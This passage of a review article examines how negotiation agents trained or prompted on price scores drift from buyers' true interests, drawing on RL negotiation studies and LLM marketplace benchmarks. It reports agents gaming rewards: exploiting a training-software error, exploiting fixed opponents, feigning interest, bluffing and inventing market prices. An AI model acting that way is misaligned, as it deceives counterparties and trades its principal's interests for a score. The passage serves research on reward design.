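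The buyers' gains averaged about 75 payoff units, with a few hundred at stake. Liang and Xu used the same data to pick the best of the three settings and to measure its gain, so a firm that had to choose in advance should expect less. The gains also may not have come from influencing the seller. In Rubinstein's theory, impatience weakens a bargainer, and some of the largest gains went to small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. A false sense of urgency may have kept these models from bargaining badly. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when both sides choose what to tell their agents.

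### Distortions that nobody chose

An agent told that a $100 monitor is worth $66.67 will never buy one at a loss, and its only mistakes are missed purchases. If a seller's cost is $80, an agent told the true value would pay $90 and gain the firm $10, while this agent walks away. The firm accepts these missed purchases because the same instruction gets it lower prices from other sellers.

The car buyer's agent made a different mistake by accepting a deal she would have refused. Her instruction left out delivery, but not as a way to influence the dealer, and the omission won her no concession worth the wait. The firm, by contrast, knows what a monitor is really worth, so it can compare its results with that figure and raise the agent's limit if too many deals fail. Che's rule, which underweights quality, is also a deliberate distortion, like the firm's limit.

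A buyer with a good reason to distort one term in its agent's objective can still lose on another term. The monitors were the same at every price, but the drill maker could change its product. A firm that gave its drill agent a limit of $75, intending only to reduce the maker's margin, would get a drill of half the quality and end up $15 worse off than with the deal at $90.

A deliberate distortion can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone or forgotten. Sellers' costs may rise, or a new manager may find $66.67 in the agent's settings and assume that is what a monitor is worth. The agent would behave as before, but nobody would still be weighing the missed deals against the lower prices.

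## What buyer agents learn when trained on price

Reinforcement learning usually puts more optimisation pressure on an agent than a prompt does, so drift should be easiest to find in agents trained on a score. Researchers have trained negotiators this way since at least 2017.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. They first trained a model to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then had a copy of the model bargain against the original and learn from the points it won.

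Some of the resulting agents feigned interest in items they didn't want. In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent and everything else was worth nothing. The agent first asked for the hats and the books, then gave up the books and took both hats for a perfect score. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the original conversations were generally honest.

The agents' language also drifted away from human language when Lewis and colleagues let both sides of the conversation learn at once. Points depended only on how the items were divided, so the models weren't rewarded for writing like people. The researchers dealt with this by keeping the partner fixed and mixing in more training on imitating humans.

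| Agent | Points against the imitation model | Points against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the agent much better against its practice partner, an imitation model, but slightly worse against people. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the imitation model, but people often walked away, even though that earned them nothing. The planning agent averaged 8.0 points when it did reach a deal with a person, so it would have ranked first in a test that counted only completed deals.

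### A buyer trained on surplus

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, to act as a buyer. An untrained copy of the same model played the seller. They bargained over one Amazon product at a time, and each side could send up to six messages. The buyer had a private budget and the seller had a private cost. The researchers used 802 products for training and kept 128 for testing.

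If the two sides agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the budget and *C* is the seller's cost. When the budget is higher than the cost, *R* is the buyer's share of the bargaining room. Paying the seller's cost earns 1, and paying the full budget earns 0. Ending without a deal also earns 0. For some products the seller's cost is above the budget, so any deal earns a negative reward and the buyer does best to leave. A buyer that offers more than its budget, or breaks the required message format, gets −1 and the negotiation ends.

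This formula would have rewarded the car buyer's agent for its mistake. With a budget of $36,500 and a dealer's limit of $34,900, the agent scores 0.56 for the car in stock at $35,600 and 0.88 for the late car at $35,100.

Liu and colleagues anticipated one way to earn a high reward without bargaining well. A language model playing a seller sometimes agrees to a price below its cost, and a buyer trained on price could learn to provoke that error. The training software therefore checked the seller's replies and blocked any that broke the seller's cost limit.

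In each of 60 training iterations, the buyer bargained over 64 products, eight times each. The training algorithm then reinforced what the buyer did in the attempts that earned more than the others for the same product. Liu and colleagues left out the usual penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, so the reward alone determined how far the buyer's behaviour could change.

### Four phases of training

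The untrained buyer made opening offers close to its budget, which left little room to bargain. During the first 12 iterations, it learned to open much lower, and its share of the bargaining room grew.

Between iterations 12 and 20, the agent's opening offers were so low that sellers refused to deal, conversations dragged on, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell to its lowest point. The average reward levelled off because a few excellent deals made up for the many failures. A buyer who badly needed the products would have lost out during this phase, and the reward would have barely reflected it.

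From iteration 20 to 30, the agent raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. It then began lowering them again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues say this is because the agent had by then learned to persuade.

Their main example is a bottle of cologne listed at $70. It cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50, was refused once, then offered $56 and told the seller this was its maximum. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and closed at $30, for a reward of 0.79. However, the seller had announced in its first reply that it couldn't go below $30, so the buyer didn't have to talk it down very far. To show that persuasion mattered, the researchers would need to compare the same sequence of offers with and without the words.

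### Results against familiar and unfamiliar sellers

On the 128 test products, the trained buyer earned almost twice the reward of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The buyer offered more than its budget in 10.35% of negotiations before training and 0.10% after. Almost all of that drop came within the first few iterations, which suggests that training can enforce a limit quickly when the reward includes it.

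The researchers then replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never faced.

| Buyer | Reward, training seller | Deals, training seller | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals, GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 91.8% | 0.12 | 92.6% |

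The trained buyer agent still earned more than twice as much as any other, but it now failed to reach a deal in a quarter of negotiations. Whether it was the better agent in this test depends on how much a missed deal hurts the buyer it represents.

### What a missed deal costs

The agent gets the same reward for missing a deal as for closing one at its full budget. That is correct if the budget is the buyer's true reservation price, because the buyer is then indifferent between the two. But people often set budgets below what a product is worth to them. The firm that valued monitors at $100 deliberately gave its agent a budget of $66.67, so each monitor it bought was worth $33.33 more to it than the agent's score reflected.

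Suppose each completed deal is worth an extra *x* to the buyer, measured as a multiple of the bargaining room. The trained buyer and the GPT-5.4 buyer are then equally good when

0.408 + 0.750*x* = 0.182 + 0.914*x*

which gives an *x* of about 1.4. If a completed deal brings more extra value than that, the buyer is better off with GPT-5.4, which bargains less well but misses fewer deals.

This calculation depends on whether the buyer's reported share of the bargaining room is an average over all negotiations or only completed deals. The paper defines it over completed deals only, but its appendix gives the trained buyer 0.4081 for both this share and its average reward. With 25% of negotiations failing, the two figures should differ. The share in this table may actually be an average over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero. The results for DeepSeek's thinking model fit this explanation.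 Its reported share is 0.1302, and subtracting a penalty of 1 for the 0.8% of negotiations in which it broke its budget gives 0.1222, almost exactly its reported reward of 0.1223. If this explanation is correct, 0.408 and 0.182 are true average rewards, and the break-even value of 1.4 is right. If the figures are shares of completed deals, the rewards fall to 0.306 and 0.167, and the break-even value is about 0.85.

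For the cologne, the bargaining room is $32.76, so 1.4 times that is about $45. A shopper with a budget of $56 would have to value the bottle at more than $101 to prefer the GPT-5.4 buyer, or $84 on the less likely reading, and few shoppers would. But the bargaining room can be small compared with what the buyer would lose without a deal. If a factory budgets $520 for a part that costs its supplier $500 to make, the room is $20 and the break-even value is only $28. The factory would lose far more than that if its production line stopped for lack of the part.

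The missed deals were a problem only against some sellers. Against the training seller, both buyers closed about 92% of deals, so the trained buyer did better no matter how much a deal was worth. When the researchers told the seller to plead desperately for a higher price, the trained buyer closed 77% of deals and GPT-5.4 closed 89%, but GPT-5.4 would come out ahead only if *x* reached about 2.5. Against a seller told to be insulting, or one told to refuse nearly everything, the trained buyer earned more and closed more deals.

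### Other ways to reward walking away

A developer who trains a buyer agent has to decide what reward to give for a missed deal, and researchers have made quite different choices. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of zero for walking away, as Liu and colleagues did, but unlike them also gave zero for a loss-making deal. Their models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first imitated a stronger model's negotiations and then learned by bargaining against GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller.

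Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the bargaining room, but reinforcement learning then undid the gain. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the smaller model captured 22.4% of the room on completed deals before training, 40.8% after imitation and 20.4% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward, which the models could earn only by making a deal, so they learned to close. In negotiations where no price could benefit both sides, the smaller model, playing the seller against one opponent, sold at a loss 0.25% of the time after imitation and 6.50% of the time after reinforcement learning.

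That explanation fits the loss-making sales well but doesn't fully account for the weaker bargaining. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several negotiation tasks. In the Marketplace task, the buyer's reward was its share of the bargaining room, or zero if it walked away or overpaid. This model also began with imitation, yet its average reward rose from 0.17 before any training to 0.84 at the end.

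Bergemann and colleagues' smaller buyer also captured less surplus after reinforcement learning. After imitation training, it closed about 70% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and captured an average of 28% of the bargaining room across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it could have averaged at most 20.4%, even if it had closed every deal. One possible reason is that the reward included up to 1.5 points for valid messages and consistent offers, but at most 1 point for surplus. The total reward may have risen while the surplus fell, which would be a case of drift. If the total did not rise, the training failed to improve even the reward it was optimizing.

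Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, made the opposite choice when they trained sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms. The seller lost 0.3 points if it failed to reach an agreement, so even its worst possible contract scored better than no contract. A buyer trained with this penalty would have a reason to accept any deal, which could be right for the factory but bad for someone who can easily shop elsewhere.

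### Bluffs and invented prices

The trained buyer offered $30 for the cologne and told the seller, "I can go no higher," to close the deal, although it could have paid $56. The untrained buyer had told the seller its real maximum and then paid it. The trained buyer's false statement came with a much better price, and the reward counted only the price.

Many buyers would be happy for their agent to bluff like this, as they might themselves. Others would object to false statements made in their name, and a firm that buys from the same supplier every month might lose the supplier's trust. The reward could not represent either preference. Similarly, the agents that Lewis and colleagues trained feigned interest because only the points mattered.

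Hua and colleagues measured how training changed a buyer agent's tactics in a task based on Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. The buyer had a private target price, and its reward rose as the final price moved from the asking price down to the target. Training increased the share of its opening offers that were below the target from 3% to 78%. With an asking price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and ended up paying the full $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, refused an offer of $250 and paid $190.

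The buyer also learned to justify its offers by citing market prices or comparable items. These references appeared in 3.7% of its messages at first and 29.6% after imitation training. The task gave the buyer no information about comparable prices, so it invented some of the references, which Hua and colleagues list as a limitation. Reinforcement learning then made the buyer use phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" more often, in 13.3% of its messages.

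The invented comparisons therefore came from imitating other negotiators, before the buyer agent had received any reward for price. Removing price from the score might not have prevented them. But a reward based on price gives the agent no reason to stop inventing facts that help it get a discount.

The same training mostly stopped the agent from revealing private information. The share of messages revealing the buyer's target price fell from 52.7% to 1.0% after imitation. In Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its reservation price or budget limit, and after training almost none did. A buyer who wants an agent to be both discreet and honest would need to reward discretion and honesty separately, because a price score favours keeping the limit secret, whether by silence or by lying.

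### Learning the habits of one seller

A reward calculated from prices also depends on whom the agent negotiates with, so it is less objective than it looks. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that a fixed group of training opponents is part of the training objective, and that an agent trained hard enough will exploit those opponents. Lewis and colleagues' agents, for example, learned to repeat demands until the imitation model they trained against gave in.

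The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained shows milder signs of the same problem. Its reward fell by about half when it met the GPT-5.4 seller, but most of that drop probably came from facing a tougher seller, since the GPT-5.4 buyer's reward also fell by about half and DeepSeek's fell by more. The drop in completed deals is more suspicious, because GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek closed about as many deals with the new seller as with the old one, while the trained buyer went from 92% to 75%. It had apparently learned how low it could bid before the training seller would refuse, and the new seller was less tolerant of low bids.

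Liu and colleagues take the same test as evidence that the buyer learned general strategies instead of one opponent's habits. The results on price support this, since the buyer still won much better terms than its rivals from a seller it had never met. But the buyer's judgement of when a seller would walk away seems to have transferred less well.

Tabacof and Joglekar found a clearer case among their trained sellers. They trained the sellers against two OpenAI models and tested them against a newer OpenAI model and one of Anthropic's. They trained one small seller at ten times their standard learning rate, so each step changed the model much more. Its overall score improved, but it scored 0.175 points higher against the OpenAI buyer than against Anthropic's. For other versions of the same small model, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.08. They tested only one model from each company, so the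 cause could be something particular to those two models.

This seller also seems to have learned to exploit an error in the training software. When a seller accepted an offer but attached different terms, the software closed the deal on the seller's terms, even if the buyer had never agreed to them. The testing software ignored such additions, but the heavily trained seller still attached terms to 56% of its acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers. A buyer trained in similar software could learn to expect discounts that no real seller had offered. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of error by blocking sales below cost.

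Measuring how far training had moved a model from its original behaviour wouldn't have exposed this heavily trained seller, which failed three of the researchers' four planned checks. A much larger seller had moved further and passed all four.

Bergemann and colleagues recommend training the agent against a variety of opponents or earlier versions of itself. This should make it harder for the agent to profit from one seller's quirks, but it may not prepare the agent for sellers that adapt, such as the one Liu and colleagues trained to find the buyer with the most money.

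### Terms that price training leaves out

In the surplus experiment, each negotiation was over a single product with a fixed description, so the seller could lower the price of a cologne, for example, but couldn't substitute a worse one. The results show that training on surplus, a reward that leaves out quality, produces a tough bargainer. Because quality was fixed, they can't show whether such a bargainer would push a seller to cut quality the way the drill maker did.

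There appears to be no published experiment that trains a buyer on price alone and then measures the true value of its deals when other terms can vary. The closest evidence comes from Hua and colleagues, who tested each of their trained agents on tasks it had not trained for. One was a job interview, in which a worker and a recruiter negotiated salary, holidays, position, workplace and company. Another was choosing a meeting time that suited the agent's user.

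| Training | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job interview | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Craigslist prices | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Marketplace prices | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Job interview | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Both agents trained on price got better at the other price task and worse at the job interview. The untrained model's score varied by about 0.03 between runs, so the Craigslist agent's decline on the interview is small enough to be chance, but the Marketplace agent's is too large for that.

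This does not yet demonstrate drift. In the job interview, new instructions told the agents how much each issue mattered, so a lower score means that they pursued those preferences less effectively, which is closer to bargaining badly than to maximising the wrong thing. An agent trained only to choose meeting times did even worse in the job interview, at 0.31, so the damage is not specific to price, and narrow training of any kind may be enough to cause it.

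The agent trained on the job interview itself was rewarded for other terms as well as money. After training, the share of its agreements that gave the worker their first choice of workplace rose from 39% to around 70%. In some conversations, the untrained agent gave up several valuable terms to reach a deal quickly, while the trained agent held on to position, workplace and company and bargained over salary and holidays.

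A direct test would need few new tools. Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts already have several terms, and their software calculates what the whole contract is worth to each side. Researchers could use it to train a buyer on price alone, keep calculating the full value of its deals, and compare that value with the price score at regular points during training. If the theory of omitted terms is right, the full value should rise at first and then fall, as it did with the drills. Training a second buyer on the full value would show how much of any loss came from scoring on price alone and how much came from the training itself.

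## Agents that overspend or settle too early

No one has yet tested directly for drift, but researchers have recorded buyer agents losing money in many other ways. Some agents go over budget, pay more than the list price or take the first offer. These deals also rate poorly on the score the agent is trying to maximize, so maximizing it too aggressively can't explain them. A buyer needs to rule out bad bargaining before blaming the score for a bad deal.

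### How to tell the two apart

A buyer's total loss is the gap in true value between the best available deal and the deal the agent made. It has two parts:

loss from the score = *v*(best deal) − *v*(top-scoring deal)

loss from weak bargaining = *v*(top-scoring deal) − *v*(actual deal)

A more capable agent gets closer to the top-scoring deal, so the loss from weak bargaining approaches zero. If the score is right, that deal is also the best one for the buyer, and the total loss disappears. A wrong score still causes a loss however capable the agent becomes, and that loss should grow as the agent improves.

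In the drill purchase, the deal with the lowest price was worth $40 to the firm, while the best deal was worth $70.

| Price the agent reaches | Loss from the score | Loss from weak bargaining | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $30 | −$10 | $20 |
| $95 | $30 | −$25 | $5 |
| $90 | $30 | −$30 | $0 |
| $75 | $30 | −$15 | $15 |
| $60 | $30 | $0 | $30 |

The negative figures show how much weak bargaining saved the firm. Among the agents that reach $110, $95 and $90, each better bargainer served the firm better, so someone who compared only those agents would conclude that price was a fine score. The test needs agents that can reach the prices at which the score fails, and a measure of true value separate from the score.

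### Over budget and above the list price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of 50 real products in electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds. The buyer's prompt included the list price, a budget, and instructions to get the lowest possible price and refuse anything over budget. Only the seller had access to the wholesale cost.

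Each negotiation ran at five buyer budgets. For a laptop with a list price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. The buyer agent should always walk away with a budget of $560, because the seller would lose money at any price the buyer could afford.

| Buyer agent | Rate of going over budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
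| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

The three weakest models overspent most, as the weak-bargaining explanation predicts, but the pattern does not hold among the others. OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts of any buyer, yet it went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Getting a low price and staying within a budget seem to be partly separate abilities. Models can at least be taught to stay within a budget, since the training that Liu and colleagues gave their buyer almost eliminated offers above its limit.

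Models overspent only when their budgets were below the list price and keeping to the limit often meant leaving without a deal. Sellers likewise sold below cost more often when the buyer's budget was small.

Generous budgets led some agents to pay more than the list price. This typically happened after the seller asked for their budget early on and they revealed it, even though the prompt had told them not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price near that figure and the agent accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way.

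Agents with bigger budgets also settled sooner. Average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points between the budgets where buyers did best and worst. Part of this gap is automatic, because an agent with $700 to spend on a $1,000 laptop can't buy it without a 30% discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw agents accept a seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. The agents had apparently replaced the goal of getting the lowest possible price with that of getting a price within budget, which is easier to achieve but worse for the buyer.

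Only one of the recorded failures looks like pushing too hard on price. Some buyers kept asking for reductions until the 30 rounds ran out, even though the seller had already stated its lowest price. This deadlock was most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. When no affordable deal existed, the deadlock wasted time and computing power, but the buyer lost no surplus.

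Zhu and colleagues measured how much a weak agent costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. Against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, buyers using GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B paid about 2% more than buyers using DeepSeek-R1, and those using Qwen2.5-14B paid 1.1% more. The average payment was above $1.4 million, so property dominates these figures. Average discounts differed more, with DeepSeek-R1 getting 6.1% off the list price and GPT-3.5 getting 3.0%.

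The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. With a GPT-3.5 seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With a GPT-3.5 buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. A buyer may therefore gain less from upgrading to a better agent than from finding a seller with a poor one.

### Taking the first proposal

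In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer faced one seller at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which a buyer agent can search for businesses, question several of them and choose among their proposals. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating.

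A deal's value to the customer was

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the deal meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. A restaurant with music that charges $12 gives a utility of $22 − $12 = $10. One without music that charges $9 gives −$9, because the customer pays and gets nothing she counts as a success.

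Every model strongly favored whichever proposal came first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 100% of the time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but even then the model chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents accepted the first adequate offer without really comparing it with others, which rewards businesses for replying quickly instead of improving what they sell.

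These percentages don't show how much customers lost, since customers lose nothing when an agent takes the first of several equally good proposals. A separate experiment comes closer by measuring customers' total utility. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. The researchers suspect that the longer list led agents to start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose proposals sometimes arrived first.

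These agents stopped searching too soon, whereas the chair buyer's agent searched thoroughly but overrated an offer. Their instructions were to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price, so a hasty choice failed at the goal they were given. Bansal and colleagues likewise attribute the losses to the agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives.

The same experiment offers a rare comparison between a weak agent and a wrong score. One baseline always picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the other features, so it perfectly optimised an incomplete score. Several commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, left customers better off than this baseline did, even when the models had to find businesses through an imperfect search. The price-only rule does especially badly in this simulation because one missing feature makes a deal worthless.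 If live music were merely pleasant to have, always choosing the cheapest restaurant might have left customers better off than the models did.

### Whether agreement has become a goal

Overspending to avoid a failed deal and accepting the first proposal could have a common cause. Developers train general-purpose models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that this could make a model concede too early, even if it can work out that holding firm would get the buyer a better deal. The model would then be optimizing for agreement, a learned proxy that the buyer didn't choose, as well as for the buyer's preferences.

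This would be a version of the wrong-score problem, and better bargaining skill alone might not fix it. It would also produce different behavior from a lack of skill. An agent that miscalculates would probably reject some good deals as well as accept bad ones, and would improve when someone does the calculation for it. An agent trained to agree would probably err mainly by accepting bad deals, respond to friendliness, and keep conceding even when it has the correct value of each offer.

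A high agreement rate does not by itself show that agents settle too early. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. Agreeing was usually right because a deal could always benefit both sides. The models also took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers in the benchmark, and would have settled sooner if they had aimed only to agree.

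Under the discount factors in the prompts, the extra rounds reduced the possible surplus by between 21% and 34%. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, because a round between two language models takes seconds and may cost a real firm almost nothing.

No single effect of human-feedback training seems to explain who gained. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers received about 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. This variation is evidence against a shared bias towards buyers, but it reveals less about agreement-seeking, which would weaken both copies equally. All nine models also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. Buyers got 40% where theory predicts about 13%, and 71% where it predicts about 91%. A learned preference for deals that look fair could explain this, as could difficulty working out how much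 patience is worth.

Better evidence comes from negotiations where the agent should refuse to make a deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each, against a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. In a third of these, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price could suit both. Twelve models never made a deal in those cases, and the other did so once in 600 attempts. A general tendency to accept any deal would have produced many more. But the prompts stated each agent's limit, so the result doesn't rule out needless concessions within it.

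Zhang and colleagues compared negotiations in which the opponent's messages hinted at its attitude with others in which they gave little away. The hints were useful information, but every model captured less surplus when it received them. Friendly wording led to overly generous concessions. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, at about 6% of the bargaining room. Since Opus 4.6 also had the best overall result, the weakness looks more like a learned habit than a lack of ability. The effect shrank for all eleven retested models when the prompt included real Amazon products and their reference prices.

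GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the study, missed almost half of the deals that could have benefited both sides. In a version with business costs, it walked away 66% of the time, yet 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. It recovered very little of its lost surplus when the researchers revealed the opponent's private limit, urgency and attitude, so its main problem was lack of skill rather than missing information.

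Turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning produces more one-sided errors. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied five-party negotiations in which four votes were enough to pass a deal and one party secretly wanted the talks to fail.

| Model | Agreements, reasoning on | Agreements, reasoning off | Invalid deals, reasoning on | Invalid deals, reasoning off |
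|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 41.5% | 66.5% | 0.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 95.5% | 99.5% | 14.7% | 67.8% |

A deal was invalid if a party voted for terms worth less to it than no agreement. Without reasoning, both models made more agreements and far more invalid ones, as one would expect if they tended to accept by default and reasoning limited that tendency. But Sarker and colleagues told some of the parties to count any deal above their minimum as a success, so the prompt may have caused part of the tendency to accept.

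Comparisons of agents with people have had mixed results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that language models made concessions to win acceptance, but that agents running on GPT-4o could still earn as much as people did. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents making joint decisions about risk gave less weight to a partner's preferences than people did, and compromised more when doing so raised their own reward. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes a GPT-4.1-mini buyer that showed little resistance and a GPT-4o-mini seller that was more rigid than the human negotiators, which a universal tendency to please would not explain.

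These results fit a mild bias towards agreement better than a general drive to close deals. The bias appears to be stronger in some models, and explicit limits appear to override it easily. A cleaner test would show the agent the exact payoff from every offer and from walking away, then vary only how friendly the seller is. If the agent still accepted worse deals from friendly sellers, arithmetic errors could not be the reason.

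### What happens as models improve

In most comparisons across models, losses shrink as capability rises. In Liang and Xu's study, the share of possible surplus captured rose from 91.0% for the weakest tier of models to 96.4% for the middle tier and 98.9% for the strongest. Loss-making contracts were common in the weakest tier but fell to 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the strongest. Within the weakest tier, the rate of such contracts was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which reasons step by step, but only 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does. Liang and Xu also report that users of stronger agents got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal.

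Even with stronger models, the final price tends to follow the opening offer. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), models bargained against copies of themselves, with the seller always opening. The correlation between the opening offer and the final price, both measured relative to the bargaining room, was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only one of six models that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also found that opening offers largely determined the final deal, even when agents had correctly identified what the other side wanted. Asking agents to demand something in return for each concession made individual offers look shrewder but didn't make the final deals more efficient, which suggests that excessive generosity wasn't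 the only problem.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. Eighteen models each ran simulated online shops for a year, starting with ¥100,000, and tried to finish with as much money as possible. They bought stock from suppliers whose prices and concessions followed fixed rules. About a quarter of the suppliers were dishonest, and might inflate prices, deliver too little or send defective goods.

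| Model | Bargaining score | Spending that went to dishonest suppliers | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.672 | 18.5% | ¥1,431,000 |
| Fable 5 | 0.772 | 3.5% | ¥805,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.662 | 5.4% | ¥498,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.811 | 0.1% | ¥259,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.596 | 17.2% | ¥70,000 |

The bargaining score covers deals with honest suppliers. Buying at the supplier's lowest price scores 1, and accepting the opening quote scores 0.50. Of the 12,060 negotiations that agents finished with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal. But agents also abandoned 10.9% of the negotiations they opened, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything.

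Newer models didn't always bargain better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5. Bargaining skill was also a poor guide to profit. Opus 4.7 got the best prices but finished eighth in assets, while GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money despite ranking seventh on price and sixteenth at avoiding dishonest suppliers.

The three models with the highest bargaining scores sent less than 4% of their spending to dishonest suppliers, while the four with the lowest scores sent between 9.9% and 20.1%. If hard bargaining attracted bad goods, the best bargainers should have lost the most. The results suggest that the same skill helps models bargain and avoid fraud, although the amounts lost to fraud varied greatly between runs. They don't show how sellers react to pressure, because Fan and colleagues decided in advance which suppliers would cheat.

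These comparisons support weak bargaining as the explanation for the losses they recorded, but they were unlikely to reveal a score that misrepresented the buyer's interests. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the products stayed the same whatever the price. Liang and Xu gave each agent its full payoff formula, and Fan and colleagues told the models to maximise the same assets they later measured. In each study, the agent's score covered all of the buyer's interests as the study defined them, so greater capability could only help the buyer.

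Researchers could run the missing half of the test in Bansal and colleagues' market. They could tell models of different strengths to minimise price, leave the other requirements out of the prompt, and then calculate each customer's full utility. If the agents followed the instruction literally, the strongest should come closest to the cheapest-price baseline and might serve customers worst. But a strong language model might ask whether the customer cared about anything besides price. Greater capability would then reduce the harm from both incomplete instructions and weak bargaining, so comparing models by capability alone could no longer separate the two.

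## Whether people prefer the deals that score best

In the studies that compared stronger and weaker models, the researchers themselves decided what each deal was worth to the buyer. Researchers can also check a score by asking people which deals they prefer and seeing whether those deals score best. If people disagreed with the score more as agents got better at maximising it, that would be evidence of drift.

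### Fitting a score to human judgements

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) set out to build a score that reflects people's preferences better than profit does. They first created AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets in which one language model buys from another. It covers nine types of product, from cameras to wine, and nine sets of market conditions. In some markets the seller has only the product the buyer wants. In others it also has three similar products, and the buyer can save money by settling for one of them.

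Their score, MERIT, adds up three components:

MERIT = α × CS + β × NP + γ × AR

CS = (*W* − *P*) / (*W* − *C*)

NP = (*P*₀ − *P*) / (*P*₀ − *C*)

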